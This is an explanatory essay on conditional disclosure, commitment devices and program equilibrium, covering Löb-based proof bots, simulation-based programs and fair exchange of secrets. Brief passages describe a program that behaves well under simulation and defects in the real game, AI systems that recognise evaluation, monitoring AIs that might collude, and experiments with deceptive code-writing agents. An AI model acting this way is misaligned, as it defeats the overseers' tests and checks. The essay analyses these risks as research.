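A contract that discloses private information too early can be exploited. In *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, Peters and Szentes (2012) let players write contracts in a formal language, with each contract's effect depending on the text of the others. Without private information, they obtain a folk theorem. With private information, the players can reach fewer outcomes than a central designer of the rules could. In an earlier version, Peters and Szentes (2009) explain that the contracts a player offers may depend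 on its type, and so reveal it. Another player can then write a contract that departs from the agreement and exploits what the first player's contract revealed. Players who want to conceal their types can sign contracts that only narrow down their actions, and make the final choice later.

If country 2 signed a different contract depending on which of the two sites was its weak point, country 1 could submit a contract that offered no peace and attacked whichever site country 2's contract revealed to be weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe Peters and Szentes's devices as disclosing unconditionally, which leaves the punishing player open to exploitation. As a result, these devices support a smaller set of payoffs than the devices of Forges or of DiGiovanni and Clifton.

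### Peace between the two countries

Without devices, country 1 offers country 2 a share of 0.2. Country 2 accepts if it is weak and fights if it is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that country 2 admit the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering a share equal to country 2's chance of winning a war and to leaving the weak point alone.

Country 2's device would let the inspectors in and accept the resulting offer if country 1 used the matching device. Otherwise it would keep them out. Country 1's device would use the inspectors' finding to offer 0.7 to a strong country 2 or 0.3 to a weak one, and would not attack. The inspectors would still find the weak point, but by then country 1 would no longer be free to exploit it.

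A strong country 2 would get 0.7 instead of the 0.6 it expects from war, and a weak one would get 0.3 instead of 0.2. Country 1 would get 0.3 in the first case and 0.7 in the second, which averages 0.5, the same as before. War would have destroyed 0.2 half of the time, so peace saves 0.1 on average, and this division gives all of it to country 2.

If country 1 had to rely on country 2's word, a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.7, so the division is not incentive compatible and Forges's devices could not support it. Inspection prevents this. A weak country that submits the matching device gets 0.3, because the device lets the inspectors see its army. One that submits a different device faces country 1's punishment, and would get only 0.2 even if country 1 only repeated its old offer.

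Other divisions are possible. If country 1 kept the savings from peace, it would offer country 2 only what country 2 could expect from fighting, which is its chance of winning minus 0.1.

| Arrangement | Strong country 2: country 1 gets, country 2 gets | Weak country 2: country 1 gets, country 2 gets | Country 1's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No devices | 0.2, 0.6 (war) | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Inspection, share equal to chance of winning | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.5 |
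| Inspection, share 0.1 below chance of winning | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.6 |
| No inspection, flat share of 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4 |

With the numbers used here, efficiency does not require conditional disclosure, although DiGiovanni and Clifton write that it does in this example. Giving country 2 a flat share of 0.6 also keeps the peace, and it is incentive compatible because the share does not depend on country 2's strength. Country 1 gets only 0.4, but that equals its floor, so Forges's devices can support the split. Country 2 would use its device to threaten to refuse any share below 0.6 and fight, even if its army were weak.

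Commitment alone cannot produce a peace that leaves everyone at least as well off as before. Without inspection, a peaceful deal has to give both types of country 2 the same share, or the type with the smaller share would imitate the other. A strong country 2 needs at least 0.6 to match what it gets from war, so country 1 gets at most 0.4 instead of 0.5. With inspection, country 1 can give the larger share only to a country 2 that is actually strong.

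### Who gains from the agreement

The folk theorem guarantees each player its floor, which may be less than it would have received without any devices. For example, in the sale where both sides' values lie between $0 and $100, each side gains about $7.03 on average in the simple game, where both name a price and trade halfway between the two. Under a binding agreement to trade at the midpoint of their proven values, each would gain about $8.33 on average.

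But a buyer who values the object at $100 would lose by this change. In the simple game he bids $75, and sellers ask for less than they would if they knew how much he wanted the object. He gains about $28.13 on average, compared with $25 under the midpoint rule. Every buyer with a value above about $85 would also lose, as would, by symmetry, every seller with a value below about $15. They would refuse to submit the matching device if refusing meant returning to the simple game, but they submit it in DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibrium because the punishment for refusing is no trade.

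A better rule can persuade them. The parties could commit to trade at the price the simple game would have produced whenever it would have led to a sale, and at the midpoint of their true values whenever it would have missed a worthwhile one. They would compute both prices from proven values. The buyer with a value of $100 would then gain about $29.69 on average, and no type on either side would do worse than before.

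The same construction works in general, starting from any equilibrium of the base game. For each combination of types, it replaces the equilibrium outcome with an efficient one that leaves every player at least as well off. The new payoffs are also above the floors, because each player's original action was already its best response to the others' actions. Conditional disclosure therefore always allows at least one efficient agreement that no type would have reason to reject in favour of the original equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee that the players will choose this agreement, and it also allows far less even-handed ones.

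### When weaker forms of disclosure are enough

DiGiovanni and Clifton compare conditional disclosure with simpler kinds, assuming throughout that players can make binding commitments about their actions. If players can disclose conditionally, an outcome has to meet only the theorem's two conditions, whether players can prove separate facts or only their whole type at once.

If the two sides can disclose only unconditionally and only their whole type, the two conditions are no longer enough. Either unraveling must also lead every type to disclose, or the outcome must be incentive compatible. The weak-point example meets neither requirement when country 2's share equals its chance of winning. Country 2 keeps the inspectors out, so unraveling fails, and a country with a weak army would pretend to be strong, so the outcome is not incentive compatible.

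If players can disclose unconditionally but choose which facts to prove, the outcome has to be incentive compatible only with respect to what remains secret after unraveling. Suppose country 2 could prove its army's strength without revealing the location of its weak point. It might then prove its strength because silence would look suspicious, and only the location would remain secret. A peaceful division does not depend on the location, so country 2 would gain nothing by lying about it. Commitments of Forges's kind could then support the division without conditional disclosure.

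Partial disclosure is not always enough to prevent fighting. The village on the mountain can prove any true statement about its warriors' camp, yet in one equilibrium the weaker villages stay silent and fight. Suppose the camp is 0.3 from one edge and 0.7 from the other, as before. With a conditional device, the village could reveal the camp only to an attacker who had already committed to a split that gave the village about 0.58, as much as it gets from fighting. The attacker would then keep 0.42 instead of about 0.19. DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open exactly which games need only partial, unconditional disclosure to prevent fighting.

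### Binding the players

The theorem assumes that a device carries out whatever it contains, including disclosures and punishments its owner later regrets. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledged in 2023 that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time could do this. They presented the result as an ideal standard for bargaining without a trusted third party.

In the weak-point example, country 1 would be tempted to break its commitment as soon as the inspectors reported. It could cut its offer by 0.1, to the least that country 2 would accept, and gain another 0.1 by striking the weak point. To deter this, the penalty for breach would have to be certain and exceed 0.2, a fifth of the territory's total value.

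Threats are a separate problem, because parties who can enforce an agreement may be unable to enforce punishments when there is none. *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* (Celik and Peters, 2014) analyses players who can bind themselves only by unanimous agreement. If they disagree, the contracts are void and everyone acts in their own interest. For instance, a firm that wants a rival to join a cartel cannot threaten to cut its price to zero if the rival declines.

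An agreement between the two countries could survive this restriction. If a strong country 2 received 0.65 and a weak one 0.25, both types would do better than without a deal, and country 1 would expect 0.55 instead of 0.5. This agreement needs no threat, as long as country 1 does not read a refusal as a sign of strength. If it did, it would offer 0.6, and a weak country 2 would refuse the deal to get that offer. Agreements that rest on harsh threats would fail. For example, a strong country 2 would accept a flat share of 0.5 only if the alternative were war combined with a random strike.

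Celik and Peters also find that information can have a different effect when nobody can commit to a punishment. In their example, two firms choose how much to produce, and each firm's unit cost is private. Firm 1's cost is 48 or 56, firm 2's is 52 or 80, and the market price is 80 minus total output. If each firm's two costs are equally likely and the firms fail to agree, Celik and Peters's formulas give a firm 1 with a cost of 48 an expected profit of 196 when firm 2's cost is still secret, but only about 192, averaged over firm 2's two possible costs, when firm 2's contract offer has revealed its cost.

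Firm 1 could use the information, but firm 2 would change its behaviour too. A low-cost firm 2 that has revealed its cost produces about 9.3 units instead of 8, because it knows that firm 1 will produce less. So a firm can sometimes make refusal less attractive to its rival by disclosing information before any agreement. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's game, by contrast, the punisher's behaviour is fixed in advance as a function of its type, so additional information can only help a deviator.

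### Reading the other side's device

A conditional device is useful only if the other side can tell what it will do. Kalai and colleagues note that economists had reached different conclusions about commitments the other side cannot observe. Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly hiring an agent could not really change a game's equilibrium, but Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could drastically change the payoffs under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

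When the devices are computer programs, a player also has to show that the program it has shared is the one that controls its behaviour. Letting the other side read the program could expose the secret that the device is supposed to protect, since the code may contain it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the private information in separate modules, so that a player can reveal the strategy alone. They also suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a sealed environment. The copies would read each other's full code and report only the actions and disclosures that the devices produced. If a copy tried to send out information that another agent's device had withheld, the environment would delete its own contents.

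Developers working independently may build devices that cannot recognise each other as trustworthy. A device that discloses only when it can verify the other's commitment would then withhold its secret even from one that would reciprocate.

### Evidence, beliefs and chance

The theorem requires that every type can prove exactly what it is. If some weak armies could fool the inspectors, country 1 would gain less from the agreement. Suppose country 2's share is 0.1 below its apparent chance of winning. Country 1 then expects 0.6 with perfect inspections, and each weak army that passes for strong reduces its payoff by 0.4. If a fraction *f* of weak armies pass, country 1 expects 0.6 − 0.2*f*, which is more than the 0.5 it gets without a deal as long as fewer than half pass. Country 1 can therefore benefit from this agreement even with fairly poor inspections, whereas an agreement that gave country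 2 all the savings from peace would leave country 1 worse off than having no deal if any weak armies passed.

The players must also share a common prior. Disclosure reveals their types, but they choose their devices beforehand, so they must use the prior to judge whether the deal is worth having. Suppose country 1 believed there was only a 10% chance that country 2's army was strong. It would expect 0.74 from making its low offer without devices, but only 0.66 from giving country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. If country 2 thought that country 1 considered the two types equally likely, it might propose this deal and be surprised when country 1 refused.

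Some agreements depend less on the prior. If country 2's share is 0.1 below its chance of winning, country 1 gets 0.4 instead of 0.2 when country 2 is strong, and still gets 0.8 when country 2 is weak. Country 1 therefore never loses by agreeing, whatever odds would have led it to make the low offer. Any rule that improves on the old outcome for every combination of types has this advantage, but the parties still need to know what that outcome would have been.

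The last assumption is the shared random signal, which some bargains need because the prize cannot be divided. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which each player can fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both relinquish, neither gets anything. The players can average 5 each only by letting chance decide who relinquishes, and each must be sure the other has not rigged the draw.

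The players can toss the coin without an outsider. Each can submit a number between 0 and 1 along with its device, and the devices can add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If one player chooses its number at random, with every value equally likely, then every result is equally likely too, whatever the other player submits. Neither can influence the draw alone, provided neither sees the other's number before choosing its own. To keep the numbers hidden until then, the players can use sealed envelopes or a cryptographic equivalent. In one version that Kalai and colleagues describe for a two-way draw, each player publishes a large integer with either two or three prime factors. The other player cannot feasibly work out how many factors it has, but the player who published it can later prove the number by listing them.

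## How can each side's condition refer to the other's without going round in circles?

Suppose the small manufacturer will open its books only if its rival reveals how much a merger would save, and the rival will reveal this only if the manufacturer opens its books. Both firms would follow their rules if both disclosed, but also if neither did, so the rules alone don't determine what happens. Now suppose each firm hands its rule to a computer program, which predicts what the other program will do by running it. The manufacturer's program runs the rival's, which runs the manufacturer's, and so on, so neither firm ever gets an answer.

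The devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem avoid this regress because each one only checks whether the other is a specific device, without predicting anything. Firms that wrote their rules separately would rarely pass this check, so researchers have looked for more flexible conditions.

Most of this work uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players either cooperates or defects. For example, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other loses 1. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a disclosure protocol, cooperating means revealing the secret and keeping to the agreed terms.

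### Programs that recognise their copies

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz had the players submit computer programs that read each other's source code before choosing an action. The programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player can do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. Two copies therefore cooperate. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0 instead of 2, so neither player gains by switching. This avoids a regress because a program can compare its code with the other's without working out what either program would do.

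The comparison also makes the equilibrium fragile. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that two groups might write slightly different versions of the same program, which would then defect against each other. Changing the name of one variable would be enough. To prevent this, the manufacturer and its rival would have to agree on the exact text in advance, including the pricing formula. Peters and Szentes made the same criticism of Kalai and colleagues' devices, and it also applies to the devices in DiGiovanni and Clifton's folk theorem.

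### Programs that look for a proof

A program can instead cooperate whenever it can prove that the other will cooperate, however the other's code is written. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues developed this approach in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), and Critch, Dennis and Russell extended it in *Cooperative and Uncooperative Institution Designs* (2022). The later paper's DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches every proof up to a certain length for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Nobody can exploit DupocBot as long as its system of logic proves only true statements, because it then cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it.

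Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other, provided the search allows long enough proofs. This result is harder to see, because each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. It might seem that this circularity would make the search fail and both copies defect.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *S* be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If *S* had a short enough proof, DupocBot would find it and cooperate, which would make *S* true. This reasoning can be written as a proof within the system of logic, so the system can prove "if *S* has a proof, then *S* is true". By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.

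To see why, consider another statement, *L*, which means "if *L* has a proof, then *S* is true". Arithmetic can express statements that refer to their own proofs in this way. If *L* had a proof, the system could check that proof, combine it with what *L* means, and so prove *S*. We already know that if *S* has a proof, it is true, so if *L* has a proof, *S* is true. This is what *L* means, so we have proved *L*. Since *L* has a proof, *S* is true. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that a version of the theorem still holds when proofs are limited in length, as they must be for a real program.

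The argument depends on what the program does by default. CupodBot, the mirror image of DupocBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, by the same reasoning with the two actions swapped, even though the rule sounds more generous. A bargainer who wants to trade secrets should therefore withhold unless it finds a proof that the other side will disclose, rather than disclose unless it finds a proof that the other side will withhold.

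Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) showed in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects while CupodBot cooperates and is exploited. The outcome had been an open question. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other and any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two must take opposite actions. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

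Conditions of this kind are easy to misjudge. Critch, Dennis and Russell described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and they expected it to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that it defects against everyone. If the program found such a proof, it would defect, which would make the statement true because its "if" part would be false. The statement is therefore true if it can be proved, and Löb's theorem then implies that it can be proved.

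Some matches depend on unsolved mathematics. One program defects if its opponent is exactly CupodBot and cooperates with everyone else. It cooperates with DupocBot only because its search for evidence that it is facing CupodBot fails. DupocBot must prove that this search will fail, within its length limit, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve such programs, using about 159,000 lines of machine-checked proof, and traced the other nine to this kind of problem.

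Bargainers could not rely on such programs today. Searching through every proof up to a useful length would take far too long, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs would do without running them. Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything about an opponent whose behaviour comes from a large neural network.

### Programs that simulate each other

Caspar Oesterheld's program in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 0.01, the chain contains 100 programs on average.

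A player who always defects against this program gets 3 with probability ε and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.03 when ε is 0.01, compared with 2 for cooperating. The program gives the same treatment to opponents that behave the same way, whoever wrote them, and it can simulate a neural network as easily as a short script.

This approach fails with three players. A program that simulates both of the others starts two simulations, each of which starts two more. Cooper and colleagues show that if ε is below one half, the probability that this process stops is at most ε/(1 − ε), or about 1% when ε is 0.01. If a program instead simulates just one of the others, chosen at random, and sees a defection, it cannot determine whether that player is breaking the agreement or punishing someone else for breaking it.

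### A program that trades secrets

Private information adds another difficulty, because a rival that has agreed to pay the midpoint of two values must learn both first, whereas Oesterheld's program can cooperate without any information about its opponent. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore designed a program that handles disclosure and action separately. A *disclosure call* to the program returns the list of other players who will learn its owner's type, and an *action call* returns what its owner will do in the base game.

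The calls that determine what the players really do are at level 1. When a program called at level 1 runs another program, that call is at level 2, and so on. For each level *L*, a shared source of randomness draws a number *U*<sub>L</sub> between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Every call at that level sees *U*<sub>L</sub> and the next level's number, *U*<sub>L+1</sub>. A number is low if it is below ε.

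An action call at level *L* works as follows:

1. If *U*<sub>L+1</sub> is not low, run the disclosure call of every other player. If any of them withholds its type, punish.
2. If they all disclose and *U*<sub>L</sub> is low, take the agreed action without checking anything else.
3. If they all disclose and *U*<sub>L</sub> is not low, run the action call of every other player. Take the agreed action if they all do the same, and otherwise punish.
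4. If *U*<sub>L+1</sub> is low, run a truncated version of every other player's disclosure call, which stops as soon as it tries to run another program. Take the agreed action if they all disclose, and otherwise punish.

A disclosure call at level *L* is simpler:

1. If *U*<sub>L</sub> is low, disclose to everyone.
2. Otherwise, run both calls of every other player. If they all disclose and take the agreed action, disclose to everyone.
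3. If they do not, disclose only to players who disclose in return and are also carrying out the punishment. If *U*<sub>L+1</sub> is low, skip the check on punishment.

Suppose the manufacturer and its rival both use this program. The agreed action is to merge at a price calculated from both firms' figures, and the punishment is to refuse any deal. The manufacturer's action call runs the rival's disclosure call to see whether the rival would reveal its estimate. The rival's disclosure call in turn checks whether the manufacturer would open its books and accept the price. These checks normally continue until two consecutive numbers, *U*<sub>L</sub> and *U*<sub>L+1</sub>, are low.

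At level *L*, both firms' disclosure calls then disclose outright, because *U*<sub>L</sub> is low. Both firms' action calls use truncated disclosure calls, because *U*<sub>L+1</sub> is low. Each truncated call reaches a copy of the program at level *L* + 1 that discloses outright without running anything, so truncation does not affect it. Both action calls therefore return the agreed action. The calls at level *L* − 1 detect that the other firm discloses and keeps to the agreement, so they do the same, and so on up to level 1. The two firms therefore always exchange their information and merge.

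The random numbers must be shared because each disclosure call runs two other calls, even when there are only two players. If every call drew its own number, new calls could start faster than low numbers ended existing ones, as in the three-player version of Oesterheld's program. With shared numbers, all the calls at the same level stop checking together.

The truncated calls guarantee that the process ends when one player submits a different program. That program might run other programs before deciding whether to disclose, and those might run it again. Cutting it off stops this chain but sometimes penalises an honest partner. For example, if the rival's program would disclose but always runs the manufacturer's program first, a truncated call stops it before it can answer, and the manufacturer's program treats this as a refusal.

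The last step of the disclosure call matters when there are three or more players. If one player breaks the agreement, this step lets the others share their types with each other to coordinate a punishment, as in the folk theorem, while usually hiding those types from the player who broke it.

A program must never have access to its own level. A program that could detect level 1 could break the agreement there and cooperate at every deeper level, where the other programs are testing it. For instance, country 1's program could choose peace in every simulation and then attack country 2's weak point at level 1. The source of randomness therefore gives each call two numbers but not *L* itself.

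### The price of stopping

The program is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates without checking. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that if everyone else uses it, no player can expect to gain more than

δ = *ū*((1 − ε)<sup>−2</sup> − 1)

by submitting a different one, where *ū* is the highest payoff that any player can get in the base game. The different program may do anything, provided it stops whenever the programs it runs stop. The bound contains (1 − ε)² because that is the probability that neither of the first two numbers is low. In that case, the program catches and punishes any breach.

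A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but takes more computation. Let *N* be the average number of draws needed to get two low numbers in a row. If the first number is not low, we have used one draw and must start again. If the first is low and the second is not, we have used two. Hence

*N* = (1 − ε)(1 + *N*) + ε(1 − ε)(2 + *N*) + 2ε²,

which gives *N* = (1 + ε)/ε². With *ū* = 1, the trade-off looks like this:

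| ε | Limit on the gain from switching programs (δ) | Average number of levels until two low numbers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 110 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 10,100 |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 1,001,000 |

Making ε ten times smaller cuts the possible gain about tenfold but requires about a hundred times as many levels. Oesterheld's program needs only 1/ε levels on average, because a single low number ends its chain.

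The work can grow much faster than the number of levels, because the number of calls can double from each level to the next. But most of these calls are repeats. Cooper and colleagues prove for similar programs that the average running time is infinite if every call runs afresh, but finite if the computer stores and reuses results. With two players, DiGiovanni and Clifton's program has only four different calls per level, apart from the truncated ones. With stored results, an ε of 0.01 would therefore require roughly 40,000 calls, which is practical for short scripts but would take a lot of computing if every call runs a large AI model.

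The bound is a worst case, and in many agreements nobody would gain by switching. Suppose the two countries agree that country 2 will admit inspectors and receive a share equal to its chance of winning a war. Country 1 expects 0.5 from keeping the agreement. Its program could instead make the agreed offer and attack the weak point. If ε is 0.01, one of the first two numbers is low about 2% of the time. Country 2's program then lets the inspectors in without checking, and country 1 gets 0.6 on average. The rest of the time, country 2 keeps them out and fights, and country 1 gets 0.4. Breaking the agreement therefore gives country 1 about 0.404 on average, less than the 0.5 it expects from keeping it.

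If country 2's share were 0.1 higher, country 1 would get 0.4 from the agreement, exactly its floor, and would gain 0.002 by breaking it. Bargainers can therefore remove the temptation to break the agreement, even with a fairly large ε, by choosing terms that leave each side well above its floor.

Cooper and colleagues point out that DiGiovanni and Clifton also assume their program has access to the exact probabilities with which another program would take each action. If each simulation revealed only one action, a program that broke the agreement one time in ten would pass nine tests out of ten.

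### Doing without the shared source

DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that a common device supplies the random numbers and tracks the levels. Cooper and colleagues get a similar result without a device that tracks levels, in games without private information. Their programs all receive the same long list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first low one and treats the count as its position in an imaginary repeated game. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the players at earlier positions, giving them the list with numbers deleted from the start. The simulated programs have smaller counts, so the process must end, and they cannot detect that they are being simulated.

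Each program receives a record of what everyone did at every earlier position, so it can identify who defected first. The record contains only actions, not probabilities. With a shared list, such programs can support any feasible outcome that gives every player more than its floor.

If each program has its own private list, some of these outcomes become impossible. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates dividing 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects while the others cooperate, the defector gets 14 and the others get nothing. Two pirates can stop a lone defector by each hiring a lawyer, which leaves everyone with 9, but one lawyer is not enough.

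Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4, and bases the decision on a number in its list that stays the same in every simulation. Each of the others sees it defect with probability 3/4, but because they simulate it with different lists, they may not see it defect at the same time, or when it really does. Both hire lawyers only 9/16 of the time, and the first pirate averages 10.75 pieces instead of 10. With a shared list, they would both hire lawyers exactly when the first pirate defected, so defecting would bring 9 pieces.

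To create a shared list, each player can include a random number in their program, and the programs can combine the numbers, much like the coin toss described earlier. Any finite number eventually runs out, so there is a last possible position, and a program that detected it could infer that it was not in a simulation. Cooper and colleagues hope that long enough numbers would make this impractical to exploit, but they leave the question for future work.

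### When programs see only part of each other

All of these programs can read or run the other side's exact code. In practice, a bargainer might only be able to test the other side's program on a few cases, or might only know which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. The distribution depends on the opponent's actual program, and can range from providing no information about that program to identifying it exactly.

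They prove that partial information is useless if it never reveals what a player will do. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that takes any action the player likes but looks the same to the opponent. Then, if players do not choose their programs at random, the only possible outcomes are those that would also be equilibria without any programs. For example, testing another program achieves nothing if that program can tell a test from the real game. DiGiovanni and Clifton hide the level for this reason too, and Duclaux and colleagues see the same danger in AI systems that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

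Their experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs given above and eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. When there is no uncertainty about which opponent each program faces, there are equilibria in which everyone cooperates, others in which everyone defects, and one in which both players cooperate 11/18 of the time. Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. Every population they tried ended up fully cooperative. DupocBot is the only program that has a positive probability in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

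With partial information, each program works out what it would do against every opponent it might be facing. It cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, its level of caution. Duclaux and colleagues tried nine values of α and 101 levels of transparency from 0 to 1, where transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the information removes. The information came from similarities in either the programs' behavior or their code.

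Full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With behavioural information and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Less cautious programs needed less transparency. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for information about the code. Programs that required certainty cooperated fully only when transparency was complete.

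The exact thresholds depend on the choice of programs and payoffs, and on the answers to the unsolved questions about proof lengths. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that the missing proofs were too long for the programs to find. If the programs can find them, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The researchers regard this cooperation as a danger because AI systems that are supposed to check each other might collude instead.

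The experiments do not test conditional disclosure. Both players know all the payoffs and have no private types, so the programs have no secrets to reveal. A program that wrongly trusts its opponent gets −1 instead of 0, whereas a bargainer that makes the same mistake could reveal information it can't take back.

In the two-country example, a strong country 2 should admit the inspectors only if it is at least 75% sure that country 1's program is genuine. It gets 0.6 if it keeps the inspectors out and fights. If it admits them and the program is genuine, it gets 0.7 under the agreement that gives it a share equal to its chance of winning. If the program is a fake that will attack the weak point, it gets only 0.3. The threshold is also 75% if country 2's army is weak. If the agreement gave country 1 all the savings from peace, country 2 would gain nothing from disclosing and would need to be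 certain that the program was genuine.

### Language models that read each other's code

DiGiovanni and Clifton leave open how to build their program with machine learning. They suggest using learned strategies in place of the steps that choose an action, as Adrian Hutter did for programs like Oesterheld's in *Learning in Two-Player Games Between Transparent Opponents* (2021). Hutter's agents could predict each other's moves and accounted for each other's learning. They reliably learned to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but good outcomes were much harder to reach in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to back down.

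Large language models offer another approach because they can both read and write code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes that agents express their strategies as code, which a language model interprets approximately and improves in response to written feedback. Its experiments go beyond simple games like the Prisoner's Dilemma to Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food and sometimes have to work together to do so.

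Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models understand such code, using 239 programs that people had written for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked each model whether a program would cooperate for ten rounds in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not just relying on familiar names. Models did worse on programs that made random choices.

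These scores are above the 75% that country 2 would need, but they do not show that it could trust a language model's judgement. The programs in the test came from a public library, and their authors were not trying to deceive anyone about whether the programs would cooperate. A bargainer who wanted a secret would have a strong reason to write code that only looked trustworthy. Newer models may read code more accurately, but may also be better at writing deceptive code.

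Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on the language model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before each of ten matches, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. Agents told to deceive their opponents where this would help tried to exploit them more often than the other agents did, but earned little extra by it. Agents told to cooperate honestly lost only moderately to the deceptive agents, and often added defences against what their opponent had done before.

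The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, as the agents came to rely on the opponent's past behavior. A bargainer who reveals a secret once cannot learn from earlier matches this way, and rewriting its program after a betrayal would not make the secret safe again.

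## How can two parties who distrust each other swap secrets?

The commitment devices and programs described so far exchange secrets at a single moment, but real messages arrive one after another. If the manufacturer sends its order book first, the rival can read it and withhold its own estimate of the savings from a merger, and the manufacturer can do the same if the rival goes first. Computer scientists call a swap a *fair exchange* if either both parties receive what they were promised or neither receives anything useful. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner describe two anonymous parties who want to reveal their identities to each other. Each holds a digital identity card signed by a trusted issuer, so neither can show a false one, but whoever sends a card first may get nothing back.

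### The last message

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi showed in 1980 that two parties who follow a fixed script cannot solve this problem by themselves. Each message gives new information only to its recipient, so one party must be able to work out the other's secret first. If that party is dishonest, it will stop before the other can do the same. Adding acknowledgements or further steps only changes which message gives a party this opportunity.

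This argument covers scripts without random choices. In 1986 Richard Cleve extended the result to protocols with random choices by studying how two parties can toss a coin through messages. If fair exchange were possible, each party could pick 0 or 1 at random, they could swap numbers, and the result would be heads if the numbers matched. But Cleve proved that no protocol with a fixed number of rounds guarantees a fair toss.

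We can see why by considering what result each party would announce if the other quit at each point in the exchange. The two announcements are independent before the first message, so they agree half the time, and they always agree after the last one. With *r* rounds of two messages each, at least one message must therefore raise the chance of agreement by 1/(4*r*) or more. The recipient of that message briefly knows more about the result than the sender, and can shift the odds by quitting whenever the result looks bad. More rounds can reduce this advantage, but only roughly in proportion to 1/*r*, and never to zero.

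The coin toss with sealed numbers described earlier has the same weakness, because whoever opens their number second already knows the result and can refuse to open it. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid the problem by assuming a trustworthy random signal, drawn only after everyone has submitted a device. Players without such a signal would need some way to penalise a refusal.

Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner gave another proof in 1999, for networks where a message can take any length of time, so a party cannot tell whether the other has quit or is just slow. If fair exchange were possible, two computers could always use it to agree on a decision, because both would know whether the swap had succeeded and could choose one action for success and another for failure. But computer scientists had already proved in 1985 that no fixed procedure guarantees agreement on such a network if even one computer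 might crash. Time limits do not solve the problem, because Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved that even when computers work in step, fair exchange is impossible unless everyone trusts an identified participant beforehand.

Two bargainers must therefore either find someone or something they both trust, or settle for less than complete fairness.

### Revealing a key bit by bit

Two firms can make an exchange almost fair by revealing their secrets gradually. Suppose each firm encrypts its figures with a key of 128 binary digits, or bits, and sends the encrypted file. The firms then take turns revealing one bit of their keys, proving that each bit is genuine. A firm that stops early is never more than one bit ahead. Each missing bit doubles the number of keys to try, so the cheated firm has at most twice as much guessing left as the cheat.

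This protects the firms only if they have similar computing power. Suppose the manufacturer can try about a billion keys per second (2<sup>30</sup>) and the rival about a trillion (2<sup>40</sup>). If the rival stops the exchange when it still lacks 60 bits, it can find the rest within about 12 days, while the manufacturer, which lacks 61 bits, might need 68 years.

Even a short lead can be enough if the secret can be used to attack the other side. A country that finds its opponent's weak point in an hour can attack while the opponent is still halfway through its own search.

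### A referee for disputes

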